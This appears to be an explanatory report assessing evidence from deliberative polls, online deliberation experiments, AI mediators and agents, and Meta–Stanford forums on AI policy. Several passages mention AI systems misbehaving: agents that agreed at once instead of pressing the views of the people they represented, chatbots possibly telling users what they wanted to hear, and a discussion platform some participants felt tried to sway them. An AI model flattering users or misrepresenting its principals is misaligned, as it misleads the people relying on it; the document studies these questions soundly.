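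The organisers say in Persuasion that later projects on climate change and democratic reform reproduced the convergence between parties, and that the climate project also affected voting in the 2022 midterm elections. The same team ran these replications with much the same design, so a replication by an independent team with its own briefing would be a stronger test. Siu, in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, is extending the work with two follow-up surveys of participants in a July 2024 event for more than 400 young voters.

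### Changed views and better-considered views

A skilful advertisement can also produce a significant difference from a control group, so researchers need evidence about how participants reached their new views to show that those views were better considered.

Researchers most often measure knowledge. In New Haven, the average share of correct answers to eight factual questions rose from 37% to 59%. In Manchester, the share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. So people learn at these events, but a quiz cannot show whether they learned a fair selection of facts. The two facts that Manchester participants learned best were that Britain had more prisoners than its neighbours and more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined. Both are true, and they make prison look overused. Someone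 who wanted longer sentences might have included a question about how many burglars never went to prison.

It would help to know whether the people who learned most also changed most. On four of the five measures of opinion in Manchester, participants who answered all seven scored questions correctly at the end had moved between 7 and 10% of the scale further than those who answered none correctly, in the same direction as the sample as a whole. Luskin and colleagues compared participants by what they knew at the end, not by how much they had gained, because a participant who knows all the answers beforehand cannot improve her score however much she learns. This means the result could also reflect well-informed people being quicker to change their minds.

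Another measure is whether people's preferences fit together. Suppose that a third of a group ranks three options x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y. Two-thirds then prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x, so whichever option wins, a majority would rather have another. This can't happen if the options can be lined up so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it, a pattern called single-peakedness. Farrar and colleagues measured how close participants came with

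S = m/n

where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number of them whose rankings fit one such line.

On revenue sharing, S rose from 0.52 to 0.80 over the weekend. In the first round, it rose by 0.21 among those discussing the issue and by 0.07 among the others, so the sessions probably caused much of the increase. On the airport, S rose only from 0.77 to 0.81. A higher S makes a majority result more meaningful because participants are choosing along the same dimension. But it may not reflect independent thought, since Farrar and colleagues acknowledge that participants may just adopt the ordering that political elites conventionally use.

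As a further test of consistency, Fishkin and colleagues examined whether people vote in line with their policy views. The link between views and votes was stronger among participants than among controls, and they read this as a sign that deliberation had made people better at turning preferences into votes. But the link was already stronger when they used the views participants had held before the weekend, and this difference showed little trend over time. Its coefficient was −0.92 using views from before the weekend, −0.78 using views from the end of the weekend and −1.08 using views from ten months later, where a larger negative number means a closer link among participants relative to controls.

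The closest measure of whether people weigh reasons is whether they can state the case against their own view. *How Can You Think That?* (2013) reports on a deliberative poll about schools in Northern Ireland that used open-ended questions to ask what reasons supporters and opponents of various policies might give. Participants learned more of the opposing arguments, even in a deeply divided society. A participant who can't state an opposing argument hasn't weighed it, though one who can may not have given it a fair hearing. The questions are easy to add to a survey, and asking them of a control group would show how much of the learning came from the event.

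## Experiments on moving deliberation online

Participants in an online deliberative poll still get the briefing, the small groups, the questions to experts and the confidential final survey, but they lose the shared meals, the conversations in corridors and the physical presence of people who disagree with them. Newer systems also replace the moderator, and sometimes the other participants, with software.

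### Two polls on US foreign policy

In the weeks before the Iraq war, Stanford and its partners ran two deliberative polls on American foreign policy, one in Philadelphia and one online. Both used the same briefing and almost the same questionnaire. Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar (2004), in *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy*, describe the two designs:

| | Face to face | Online |
|---|---|---|
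| Recruitment | A new random sample | Members of a survey panel that was itself recruited at random |
| Discussion | One weekend in January 2003 | Two one-hour sessions a week for four weeks |
| Small groups | 24, with trained moderators | 15, with trained moderators, by voice only |
| Experts | Answered questions in person | Posted answers on a website |
| Control group | Surveyed only afterwards | 219 people, surveyed before and after |

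The online group had 280 members. Those who had no computer received one, and the others received $300.

Nobody randomly assigned participants to a mode. The two samples came from different sources, and they disagreed before the discussions began. The table shows average attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1, with a dagger for changes that were significant at the 5% level:

| Attitude | Face to face: start | Change | Online: start | Change |
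|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend more on foreign aid | 0.478 | +0.246† | 0.312 | +0.098† |
| Stay involved in world affairs | 0.744 | +0.105† | 0.665 | +0.019 |
| Fight poverty and disease abroad | 0.589 | +0.094† | 0.448 | +0.030† |
| Promote democracy abroad | 0.633 | +0.054† | 0.511 | +0.025† |
| Act together with other countries | 0.733 | +0.053† | 0.735 | +0.012 |
| Protect human rights abroad | 0.701 | +0.026† | 0.584 | +0.046† |
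| Fight terrorism | 0.800 | +0.021† | 0.805 | −0.005 |
| Protect the environment | 0.778 | −0.007 | 0.686 | +0.029† |
| Extend free trade | 0.492 | −0.014 | 0.348 | +0.047† |

Both groups moved significantly in the same direction on four of the nine attitudes, and they did not move significantly in opposite directions on any. But the average change, ignoring direction, was about 0.069 face to face and 0.035 online. The Stanford News Service's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues* reported that the online results "closely match" the face-to-face results, which was roughly true of the direction of change but not of its size.

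The online participants also learned less. On the nine factual questions that both groups answered, the share of correct answers rose from 35% to 47% in Philadelphia and from 37% to 41% online. The difference may be due to time rather than the online format, since eight separate hours allow much less deliberation than a weekend. Luskin and colleagues expect that online groups would eventually overtake a weekend event if they met for long enough, but they did not test this.

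The online poll looks better in one respect. In Manchester, people who knew more at the end had moved further in the direction of the whole sample. This pattern was statistically significant for five of the six attitudes that changed online, but for only one of the seven that changed in Philadelphia. Luskin and colleagues suspect that the Philadelphia discussions, held just before the decision to go to war, were more partisan and focused on the war, which few of the factual questions covered. So online discussion may have been calmer and more responsive to facts, or the factual questions may have missed what people learned in Philadelphia.

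Neither online nor face-to-face deliberation showed much sign of group polarisation. In both modes, small groups moved away from the average of all participants in about 40% of cases. Opinions within groups converged in 64% of cases online and 73% face to face, compared with 53% in Manchester. Convergence could have been more common in person because of social pressure, or because people had more time to persuade each other.

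### The Finnish nuclear power experiment

Grönlund, Strandberg and Himmelroos (2009), in *The challenge of deliberative democracy online*, compared face-to-face and online deliberation on whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. They first surveyed a random sample of adults and invited them to a one-day event, where participants received impartial information, questioned experts and talked in 12 groups of about a dozen. They later repeated the experiment online. The two events had broadly similar outcomes.

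Here, too, the organisers did not randomly assign participants to deliberate online or in person. They did assign people at random to small groups, but the online version was a separate, later event. Any difference between the two could reflect who took part or what had happened in the meantime. Similar outcomes are also limited evidence that the format had no effect, because a difference in recruitment could have hidden one.

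Baek, Wojcieszak and Delli Carpini wrote in *Online versus face-to-face deliberation* (2012) that no study had systematically compared the two settings. Their evidence came from a survey of a national sample of Americans. Such a survey can describe who talks about politics in each setting, but people choose where they talk, and that choice may explain any difference in what they gain from the discussion.

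### Stanford's automated moderator

In Bürgerrat's interview *Online deliberation is not worse*, Kimmo Grönlund said that in his experiments, online deliberation had not necessarily been worse than meeting in person. But online groups still need staff. He described plans for a citizens' assembly on Zoom during the pandemic, with a moderator and a technical facilitator for each group of eight to ten people. At two staff per group, an event with 104 groups would need 208 staff.

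Stanford's platform, which also hosted Meta's forum, uses software to moderate discussions. The software manages a queue of 45-second turns, prompts quiet members to speak, and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It takes members through the proposals one by one, showing some initial arguments for and against each, and helps them choose two questions for the experts. It also produces transcripts almost immediately.

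The software polls the group on whether they have covered the arguments on both sides, and moves on if they say they have. The software therefore doesn't have to judge people's arguments, but a bored group can vote to finish early. A group may also believe it has covered both sides because nobody present knows the best argument for one of them. A trained moderator might notice the gap, but moderators who supply arguments can steer the group.

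In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025) studied the platform in a 2021 deliberative poll on climate and energy. The poll had 962 participants in 104 groups and a control group of 661. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On 22 of the 27 most polarised questions, the change was significant compared with the control group. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more open to new nuclear plants.

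A year later, participants who considered climate important were more likely than other participants to want Democrats to control Congress, while the control group showed almost no such link. The team found no similar effect for crime or democracy, which the groups had not discussed. Participation had no strong direct effect on which party people preferred, but the results suggest that the online event had a lasting influence on how they connected climate to their votes.

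The study gives good reason to think that people can change their minds in groups moderated by software. It does not show that the software moderates as well as a person would, because every participant had the automated moderator. To compare the two, *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* relies on participants' evaluations, which were at least as high as those from projects with human moderators. But those projects involved different people and subjects, and participants who have experienced only one kind of moderator have little to compare it with.

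A better test would use both human and automated moderators in the same event. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues describe such a comparison in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, with the 671 participants in Finland's citizens' parliament. The three settings are face to face with human moderators, online with human moderators, and online with automated moderation. Comparing the two online settings isolates the effect of the moderator, and comparing the two human-moderated settings isolates the effect of meeting in person. Both comparisons depend on having similar people in each setting.

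### The Habermas Machine

Stanford's software leaves the arguing to the participants. An AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, also writes the group's conclusion. It works in a cycle:

1. Each participant writes an opinion on the question.
2. A language model drafts a set of statements that might express the group's shared view.
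3. The system predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, then holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings.
4. Participants read the winning draft and write critiques of it.
5. The model uses the opinions and critiques to write revised drafts, and the system chooses among them.

Suppose three members of a group want adults to be free to use romantic chatbots and two worry about lonely people. The first draft might allow such chatbots if companies tell users they are talking to an AI. One of the two might object that a warning will not help someone who already depends on the chatbot, and the revised draft might add a limit on daily use. The objection has changed the text, but the other three members may not have understood it or had to answer it. How much they learn about the other side's reasons depends on what the model puts in the draft.

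The simulated election described in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds two more sources of error. The predicted rankings may be wrong, as Remesh's predicted votes may be, and the winner may depend on the voting rule. Asking participants to rank the final few drafts themselves would remove the first problem.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiments and reports that participants often preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This is evidence that the machine writes acceptable group statements, but it does not show that participants weighed the other side's reasons, because a person may prefer a statement that is clearer or closer to what she already thought. The comparison also covers only writing the statement, a small part of what a moderator does in a citizens'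 assembly.

### AI that introduces missing viewpoints

An AI that looks for common ground can only find it among the people taking part. If they already mostly agree, it may strengthen their existing beliefs. Xia, Wang and colleagues compared this approach with one that brings in views from outside the group in *Consensus or Diversity?*.

They tested the two approaches on two Dutch climate policies, one requiring homeowners to make buildings more energy-efficient and the other expanding offshore wind power. For the second approach, they clustered the answers of more than 12,000 people to a national survey and had a language model write a profile of each cluster. The AI then chose the profile whose views were most clearly missing from a discussion, looked up evidence and argued from that perspective. In a group that favoured compulsory insulation, for example, it might argue for homeowners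 who could not afford the work. The AI in the first approach summarised the discussion and suggested compromises.

Each group of four talked in an online chatroom for five rounds of two and a half minutes, and the AI intervened after each round. With the AI that introduced missing views, the average opinion in most groups became more moderate. With the AI that looked for common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they had already leaned. Participants also rated the AI that introduced missing views higher for balancing the arguments (5.17 vs. 3.98) and for reducing pressure to fit in (4.50 vs. 3.86).

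Only 16 students took part, all from one master's course, so one talkative student could have produced much of the difference. The groups also differed in their initial opinions, and there was no condition without AI, so Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The idea is worth testing in a larger trial, especially for online events that recruit through an open link, where organisers cannot ensure that every group includes opponents.

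### Agents that speak for people

Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested AI agents that take part in a discussion on a person's behalf. They recruited 746 Americans from Prolific, an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Participants divided a budget among four priorities for AI safety. On privacy, for instance, the four were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

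Every participant tried three processes, in random order and on different topics:

- In "direct discussion", the participant talked with four AI agents playing other people.
- In "pluralistic agents", an AI interviewed the participant and then represented them in a discussion with other agents.
- In "single AI", one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget on its own, using mock interviews with four invented people as well.

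Most participants preferred taking part themselves. On a ten-point scale, direct discussion averaged 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The calculation is

share recovered = (agents − single AI) / (direct discussion − single AI)

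They measured satisfaction in three ways, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. The differences in this table are in standard deviations:

| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
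| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

(The published 82% presumably comes from unrounded figures.) The 68% is therefore the most favourable of the three results for satisfaction.

In this experiment, "direct discussion" meant arguing with machines, not with other people. Participants preferred this to having a machine argue for them, but the experiment does not establish how either would compare with a deliberative poll. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to imagine a discussion with other humans, they split evenly between preferring that and preferring the agents.

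Satisfaction is also a poor measure of reflection, since a participant may like an agent because it saved her the effort of thinking about the question. A closer measure is how much people changed their own budgets. The average change was 15.4 percentage points in direct discussion and 13.9 with the agents. Some of this must be noise, and no comparison group simply answered again after a break. But participants did both, so the difference suggests that arguing for oneself changes opinions slightly more than reading what an agent argued.

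Agents may also represent people unequally. In 5,947 discussions between agents for simulated people, Anthis and colleagues measured each person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one they wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ|pᵢ − gᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the percentage the person wanted to give priority i, and gᵢ is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settled on 25 percent for each, the absolute differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

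People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude, and less if they ran on Mistral's model. An organiser could give everyone the same model and word limit, but participants who know how to instruct an agent would still have an advantage.

The agents also agreed too readily in an earlier experiment. In all 1,000 discussions about governing swarms of AI agents, they agreed on a policy at the first opportunity. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because dividing money forces a choice between priorities. Disagreements about values can be just as hard to settle through discussion, so quick agreement between agents is a reason to doubt that they were pressing the views of the people they represented.

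### Chatbot conversations and deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether discussing proposals with a chatbot instead of a group moves opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls. The study took 65 proposals from four American polls, including the US part of Meta's 2023 forum, and recruited 4,088 people through Prolific. Three-quarters of them discussed one set of proposals with one of six language models, and the rest talked to a model about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

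For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two changes were significantly related for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). They were not significantly related among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so neither using a chatbot nor answering the questions twice explains the result.

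Disagreement, however, fell only in the deliberative polls, where the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 on a ten-point scale. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was practically unchanged (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' answers may have been what people wanted to hear, though they did not test this. Alternatively, people may soften their views when they have to explain them to someone on the other side.

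This fits the New Haven result that factual material and experts may account for much of a deliberative poll's effect. A chatbot can supply information and arguments, and apparently moves average opinion in a similar direction to the polls. If so, narrowing differences may be the part of deliberation that needs other people. But the evidence is indirect, because the polls and the chatbot study used different samples in different years.

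Hewitt and colleagues propose deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether a model influences people well. The standard is attractive because people can accept the procedure without first agreeing on which opinions are correct. But using it means assuming that deliberative polls produce considered judgments, so a model's agreement with the polls is not evidence that they do. If a poll's briefing and the model were biased in the same direction, both would move opinion that way and the model would still score well. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that no briefing is free of bias and advise against training models to match poll results. They also warn that polls go out of date, particularly on AI.

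### What voting on statements does to the voter

None of these experiments measured whether people learn anything or change their minds by voting on other people's statements. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) classes Polis as "aggregative", unlike platforms such as Kialo, where participants map the arguments for and against a claim. That label describes the software's design, and voters may still reflect on what they read.

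Control groups provide some indirect evidence that reading and rating many proposals has little effect on opinion by itself. In the climate poll, control group members answered much the same 72 questions twice, about seven weeks apart, and their views on the polarised questions hardly moved. In *DeliberationBench*, the people who chatted about travel also rated a set of proposals twice, and their views did not shift in the direction of the deliberative polls.

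Polis might prompt more thought than a questionnaire, because some of its statements include a reason and participants may see the opinion map. Organisers could test this by randomly assigning people to vote on statements with the map, vote without it, or not vote at all. All three groups would then answer the same questions about the issue and describe the best argument against their own view. If the voters did no better than the non-voters, organisers would have no grounds for saying that Polis had made opinions more considered.

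## Deliberative polls and assemblies about AI

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has run at least five deliberative polls on AI since 2023. It organised three of them with Meta, and Meta also took part in a fourth, the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025. The fifth dealt with Colorado's AI law. The table leaves out the Industry-Wide Forum:

| Event | Date | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
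| Meta forum on chatbots | October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | 1,108 |
| Meta forum on AI agents | October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | 1,033 |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies | October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 |
| Meta forum on AI wearables | November 2025 | 319 in the US | Size not published |

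Meta's forums all took place by video on the lab's automated platform.

### Romance with chatbots in four countries

In the 2023 forum, participants rated the proposal to let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Chang and colleagues give average ratings for participants and controls. A dagger marks changes that were significant at the 5% level:

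| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, before → after | 4.63 → 4.70 | 3.77 → 4.31 | 4.11 → 4.41 | 4.40 → 4.55 |
| Participants' change | +0.07 | +0.53† | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Controls, before → after | 4.92 → 5.35 | 4.83 → 4.76 | 4.38 → 4.76 | 4.67 → 4.70 |
| Controls' change | +0.42† | −0.07 | +0.38† | +0.04 |
| Net change | −0.35 | +0.60† | −0.08 | +0.11 |

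Spanish participants became slightly more permissive over the weekend, but the control group moved a little further in the same direction without discussing anything. The participants' ratings alone therefore don't show that deliberation caused the change. In Brazil, participants hardly moved while the control group became more permissive. Deliberation may have held back a shift that was happening anyway, or the gap may be due to chance, since the net change isn't significant.

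Germany is the only country with a significant net change, but some of that change may not be due to discussion. German participants began 1.1 points below the control group and ended 0.45 below it. If part of the initial gap was noise in the first survey, the gap would have narrowed without any discussion. The gap also narrowed on the proposal that developers should train chatbots to keep to friendly companionship. German participants began stricter than the controls (8.23 against 7.59) and ended closer to them (7.94 against 7.73).

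The percentages also suggest that few German opponents changed their minds. Support rose from 25.7% to 37.2%, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The share answering "don't know" fell from 13.3% to 4.6%, and the share in the middle of the scale fell from 10.9% to 7.7%. Together, these falls are about as large as the rise in support. The simplest explanation is that undecided people formed a view, although some people may have switched between support and opposition.

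In Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Fishkin said the forum "revealed the public's considered judgments". Whether that is true of the proposal on romance depends on how much consideration it received. Even if the small groups met for six hours, they would have had less than ten minutes for each of the 38 proposals, or roughly one 45-second turn per member. In that time people can learn that others disagree, but they can't explore the reasons very far.

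Recruitment may also have affected the American result, since chatbot users favoured this proposal by 20 to 30 percentage points more than non-users. About 60% of the participants were users. If only 40% had been, overall support would have been about 5 points lower, assuming a gap of 25 points.

### Where opinion moved

The forum changed some opinions. Chang and colleagues compared participants' changes in opinion with those of controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. About seven would be statistically significant by chance alone, but they found 30: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States.

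The most consistent changes concerned whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to improve its service. The table shows changes in the average rating for two versions of the proposal, with a dagger for significant net changes:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed: participants' change | −1.06 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.97 |
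| Net change | −1.15† | −0.46 | −0.49† | −0.60† |
| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history: participants' change | +0.32 | +0.24 | +0.83 | +0.52 |
| Net change | +0.57† | +0.33 | +0.99† | +0.51† |

In Germany, support for using conversations without telling the user also fell in the control group, who stayed at home, by about half as much as among participants. But all four samples moved in the same direction on both versions, and three of the four moved significantly more than their controls.

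These results are better evidence of considered judgment than the ones on romance, because participants distinguished between two versions of the same practice. They became more hostile to it when companies hid it and more favourable when users could control it. The main remaining doubt is whether the shared briefing was slanted.

### The 2024 forum and attitudes to AI

A year later, Meta and the lab held a forum on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. One aim, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, was to extend public input to the Global South. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes it as five independent deliberations, one per country, on how proactive, personalised and human-like agents should be. Meta reports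 887 participants, an average of 177 per country, so a percentage for a single country has a margin of error of about 7 points.

Meta's forums have repeatedly included questions about whether AI has a positive impact on participants' lives. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the wearables forum brings the answers together:

| Forum | Country | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
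| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

All ten samples became more positive, though South Africa's barely did. The figures don't subtract changes in the control groups, so other influences may account for part of the increase. In 2023, for instance, the share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two surveys. Some people probably tried a chatbot because of the event and liked it.

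A slant towards AI in the briefings and among the experts could also explain why all ten measures increased. The 2023 results give mixed evidence on this. After deliberating, more participants in Spain and the United States agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data (up by more than 11 points in each), so the event clearly conveyed some criticism. But in Brazil, agreement that chatbots increase the spread of fake news fell from 41% to 32%. Giving half of the small groups a briefing written by critics of the industry would help show whether a slant caused the increases.

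### Colorado's AI law and AI glasses

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab took the proposals for the October 2025 deliberation from the Colorado Consumer AI Act. The act covers predictive algorithms used in decisions about people, not generative AI, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and deploy these systems.

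This design is stronger than that of Meta's forums in one respect. The proposals came from an act that legislators had passed, so no company chose the options, and each option had a definite legal meaning. The lab also recruited a national sample and a Colorado sample, each with its own control group. The Colorado groups are small, though. A percentage from the 52 participants has a margin of error of about 14 points. If opinion was evenly divided, they and the 67 controls would have to differ by about 18 points after the event for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

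The forum on wearables followed in November. Meta counts 550 participants in India and the United States, and the lab's report covers the 319 Americans. They discussed glasses with a built-in AI assistant that can record what the wearer sees and hears. The table gives their ratings for six of the proposals, with a dagger for significant before-and-after changes:

| Proposal | Rating | Support |
|---|---|---|
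| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide by themselves what to capture | 3.1 → 2.4† | 18.2% → 16.0% |
| The glasses work out what to capture but ask the wearer first | 5.6 → 5.6 | 41.3% → 46.0% |
| The wearer controls the processing and directs each capture | 7.9 → 8.6† | 72.5% → 85.5% |
| In public, people decide for themselves, following social norms | 6.8 → 7.1 | 59.2% → 67.9% |
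| In public, there are no rules | 4.2 → 3.2† | 35.8% → 24.3% |
| At work or school, the workplace or school decides | 6.5 → 7.8† | 62.7% → 80.4% |

A control group answered both surveys, but the report compares it with participants only before the event and does not give net changes. The two groups matched well at that point, differing significantly on two proposals, about as many as chance would produce.

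The 2023 forum's control groups offer a rough substitute, because their average ratings rarely moved by more than half a point. By that standard, the event probably caused the changes on workplaces (+1.3) and on having no rules (−1.0). The rise in support for letting people decide for themselves in public is much less certain, because the average rating barely changed and the fall in "don't know" answers from 10.7% to 1.7% could account for the whole increase.

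### Who writes the options and the briefing

Meta looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad. It defines a broad topic as one that affects a whole category of governance, "not just a single product". This criterion produces discussions of principle, but it steers the agenda away from questions such as whether Meta should withdraw a particular feature. Meta then develops the briefing materials with the lab and outside experts. The advisory committee that vets the materials also provides many of the experts who answer participants' questions.

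Outside vetting is a real safeguard, since a competent committee would notice if the briefing gave three strong arguments for a proposal and one feeble argument against it. A missing proposal is harder to notice. The three options for what AI glasses may capture all describe the wearer's wishes, in phrases such as "interrupt my experience to ask me for permission first", and none gives the people being filmed a say. Participants raised this problem, and one objected that constant capture would disrespect people who did not want to be recorded. But they had no proposal about bystanders' consent to rate, so the 85.5% support for the wearer's control can't show whether they thought that control was enough. Meta sells AI glasses, and a rule requiring bystanders' consent would make them much harder to use.

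Participants in a Polis conversation could have written the missing proposal for everyone else to vote on. Organisers of a deliberative poll could get some of the same benefit by letting the small groups suggest proposals on the first day and adding the most common ones to the final questionnaire. These proposals would have no earlier ratings for comparison, but their final ratings would still be informative.

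Small differences in wording can also matter as much as a missing option. The 2023 participants rated a third proposal on relationships, which would allow users to interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds", whether or not anyone had informed them. After deliberation, 63.7% of Brazilians supported this, compared with 37.7% for the version that mentioned romance. Only one version refers to the law, but romance with a chatbot is presumably legal, so at least a quarter of the Brazilian participants supported a general freedom but not one of its obvious uses. A company could cite either figure as the considered view of Brazilians.

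The 2025 forum also made participants more dependent on the briefing. Before the event, they could ask questions of a chatbot that drew only on the briefing materials, and 56.5% of them used it. The chatbot may well have helped people who find long documents difficult, but its answers would also leave out anything missing from the briefing. Afterwards, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The lab could check whether those participants came from particular groups or discussed particular proposals.

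Learning was also uneven. The share of participants who could identify a correct description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51% to 79%. The share who could identify what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%, even though one of the event's subjects was whether people should share their data for AI development.

### What Meta did with the results

The lab publishes the full results of Meta's forums, so readers can compare them with Meta's own account. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, lists four main findings from the 2023 forum. One is that majorities accept human-like chatbots if users are informed. Another is that majorities accept the use of past conversations on the same condition, and that agreement with this "rose as a result of the deliberations".

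The data don't fully support the second claim. The version of the proposal that called only for informing users gained support in Spain and the United States but lost some in Brazil and Germany, where the declines were slight. Compared with the control groups, only Spain's average rating rose significantly. Broxmeyer also writes that participants' perspectives changed by up to 20.5%, but this appears to be the largest gain on a factual question, about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate. The largest change in support for any proposal was 16 points.

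The summary does not mention romance. Yet after deliberation, 73 to 78% of participants in every country supported training chatbots to keep to friendly companionship, a larger majority than human-like chatbots had anywhere. A short summary has to leave things out, but all four of Broxmeyer's findings were fairly welcome to a company developing chatbots, whereas the companionship proposal would have restricted what Meta could offer.

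The report on AI glasses does not give the overall before-and-after ratings for the data-sharing questions, although its introduction describes sharing data in exchange for better AI products as one of the trade-offs participants considered. A later breakdown shows that rural participants were less willing than others to share personal financial data, with an average rating of 3.1 compared with 4.5 in cities and 4.6 in suburbs. The overall ratings would have been useful because Meta has a direct commercial interest in the answers.

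The forums' influence on Meta's products is difficult to trace. Meta says that an earlier forum, on bullying in virtual worlds, "played a direct role" in its decision to offer creators mute assist, a tool that detects speech automatically. This is the only product change Meta names in its overview of the forums, updated in June 2026. After the 2023 forum, Broxmeyer wrote that teams were reviewing the findings because they could help plan future work. Meta adds that public input can take time to affect decisions and may influence several at once, which is plausible but makes the claim of influence hard to check. It would be more informative for Meta to reply to each proposal that won clear support, saying whether it had adopted the proposal and why, as the authority that convenes a citizens' assembly is supposed to do.

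### Percentages and written recommendations as guidance for a model

Citizens' assemblies produce a text instead of ratings. Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024. The European Commission's citizens' panels, which usually have about 150 randomly chosen members, also end in written recommendations. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, has published the results of a 2025 assembly on AI in which 40 participants wrote 20 proposals after four days of deliberation.

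Forty people are too few to estimate national opinion, so such an assembly is useful mainly for what its members write. If they worked eight hours a day for four days, they would have had only about an hour and a half for each of the twenty proposals, including the time they spent learning. If they divided the drafting among small groups, most of them had little part in writing most of the text. The votes on each proposal and any amendments by the full assembly would then matter a good deal.

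EPFL presents the proposals alongside survey results. Malicious uses of AI worried 81% of respondents, and 68% named protecting personal data as a political priority. A government can learn people's concerns from these figures, but it still has to work out what they want done.

A company training a model has a similar problem with the results of a deliberative poll. After deliberation, 78.2% of the Brazilian participants wanted developers to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, and 63.7% wanted users to be free to interact with them in any legal way. At least 41.9% must therefore have supported both. They may have had a consistent position, such as a friendly default that an adult can change, or they may have liked the sound of both proposals. The company has to guess which, and it can choose the interpretation that suits its product.

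Assembly members who held both views would have had to reconcile them before agreeing on a text. They might write that a chatbot may play a romantic partner for an adult who has switched this on, but should encourage the user to see other people if he seems to be withdrawing from them. A developer could turn this into training examples because it covers what the model should do, for whom and with what exception. If the members also gave their reason, for instance that lonely people find it hardest to leave the chatbot, the developer would have some basis for handling a case they never discussed, such as a widow who asks the chatbot to speak as her late husband.

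Recommendations are not always this precise. One like "chatbots should respect users' emotional wellbeing" could hide the same disagreements as a vague statement on Polis. A developer could test this by giving several reviewers the recommendation and 50 sample conversations, and asking each reviewer which replies it permits. If the reviewers often disagreed, the company would still be the one deciding which replies to allow.

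Survey percentages are more useful when the proposal is a specific product feature. For example, between 78 and 88% of participants in each country supported the use of past conversations if users are informed and can see and delete their history. A developer needs little help from an assembly to interpret that result. Percentages are harder to apply to how an AI should behave, because the right reply depends on the user and the conversation, and a questionnaire can cover only a few of the possible circumstances.

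In June 2026, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed that a randomly chosen council select model constitutions, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Because members would choose a whole set of rules, they would have more reason to notice conflicts between the rules than people who rate proposals one at a time. But whoever drafted the candidate constitutions would have much the same power as whoever writes the proposals for a deliberative poll, unless the council could also amend the drafts or reject them all.

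## Opinion mapping used to set AI values

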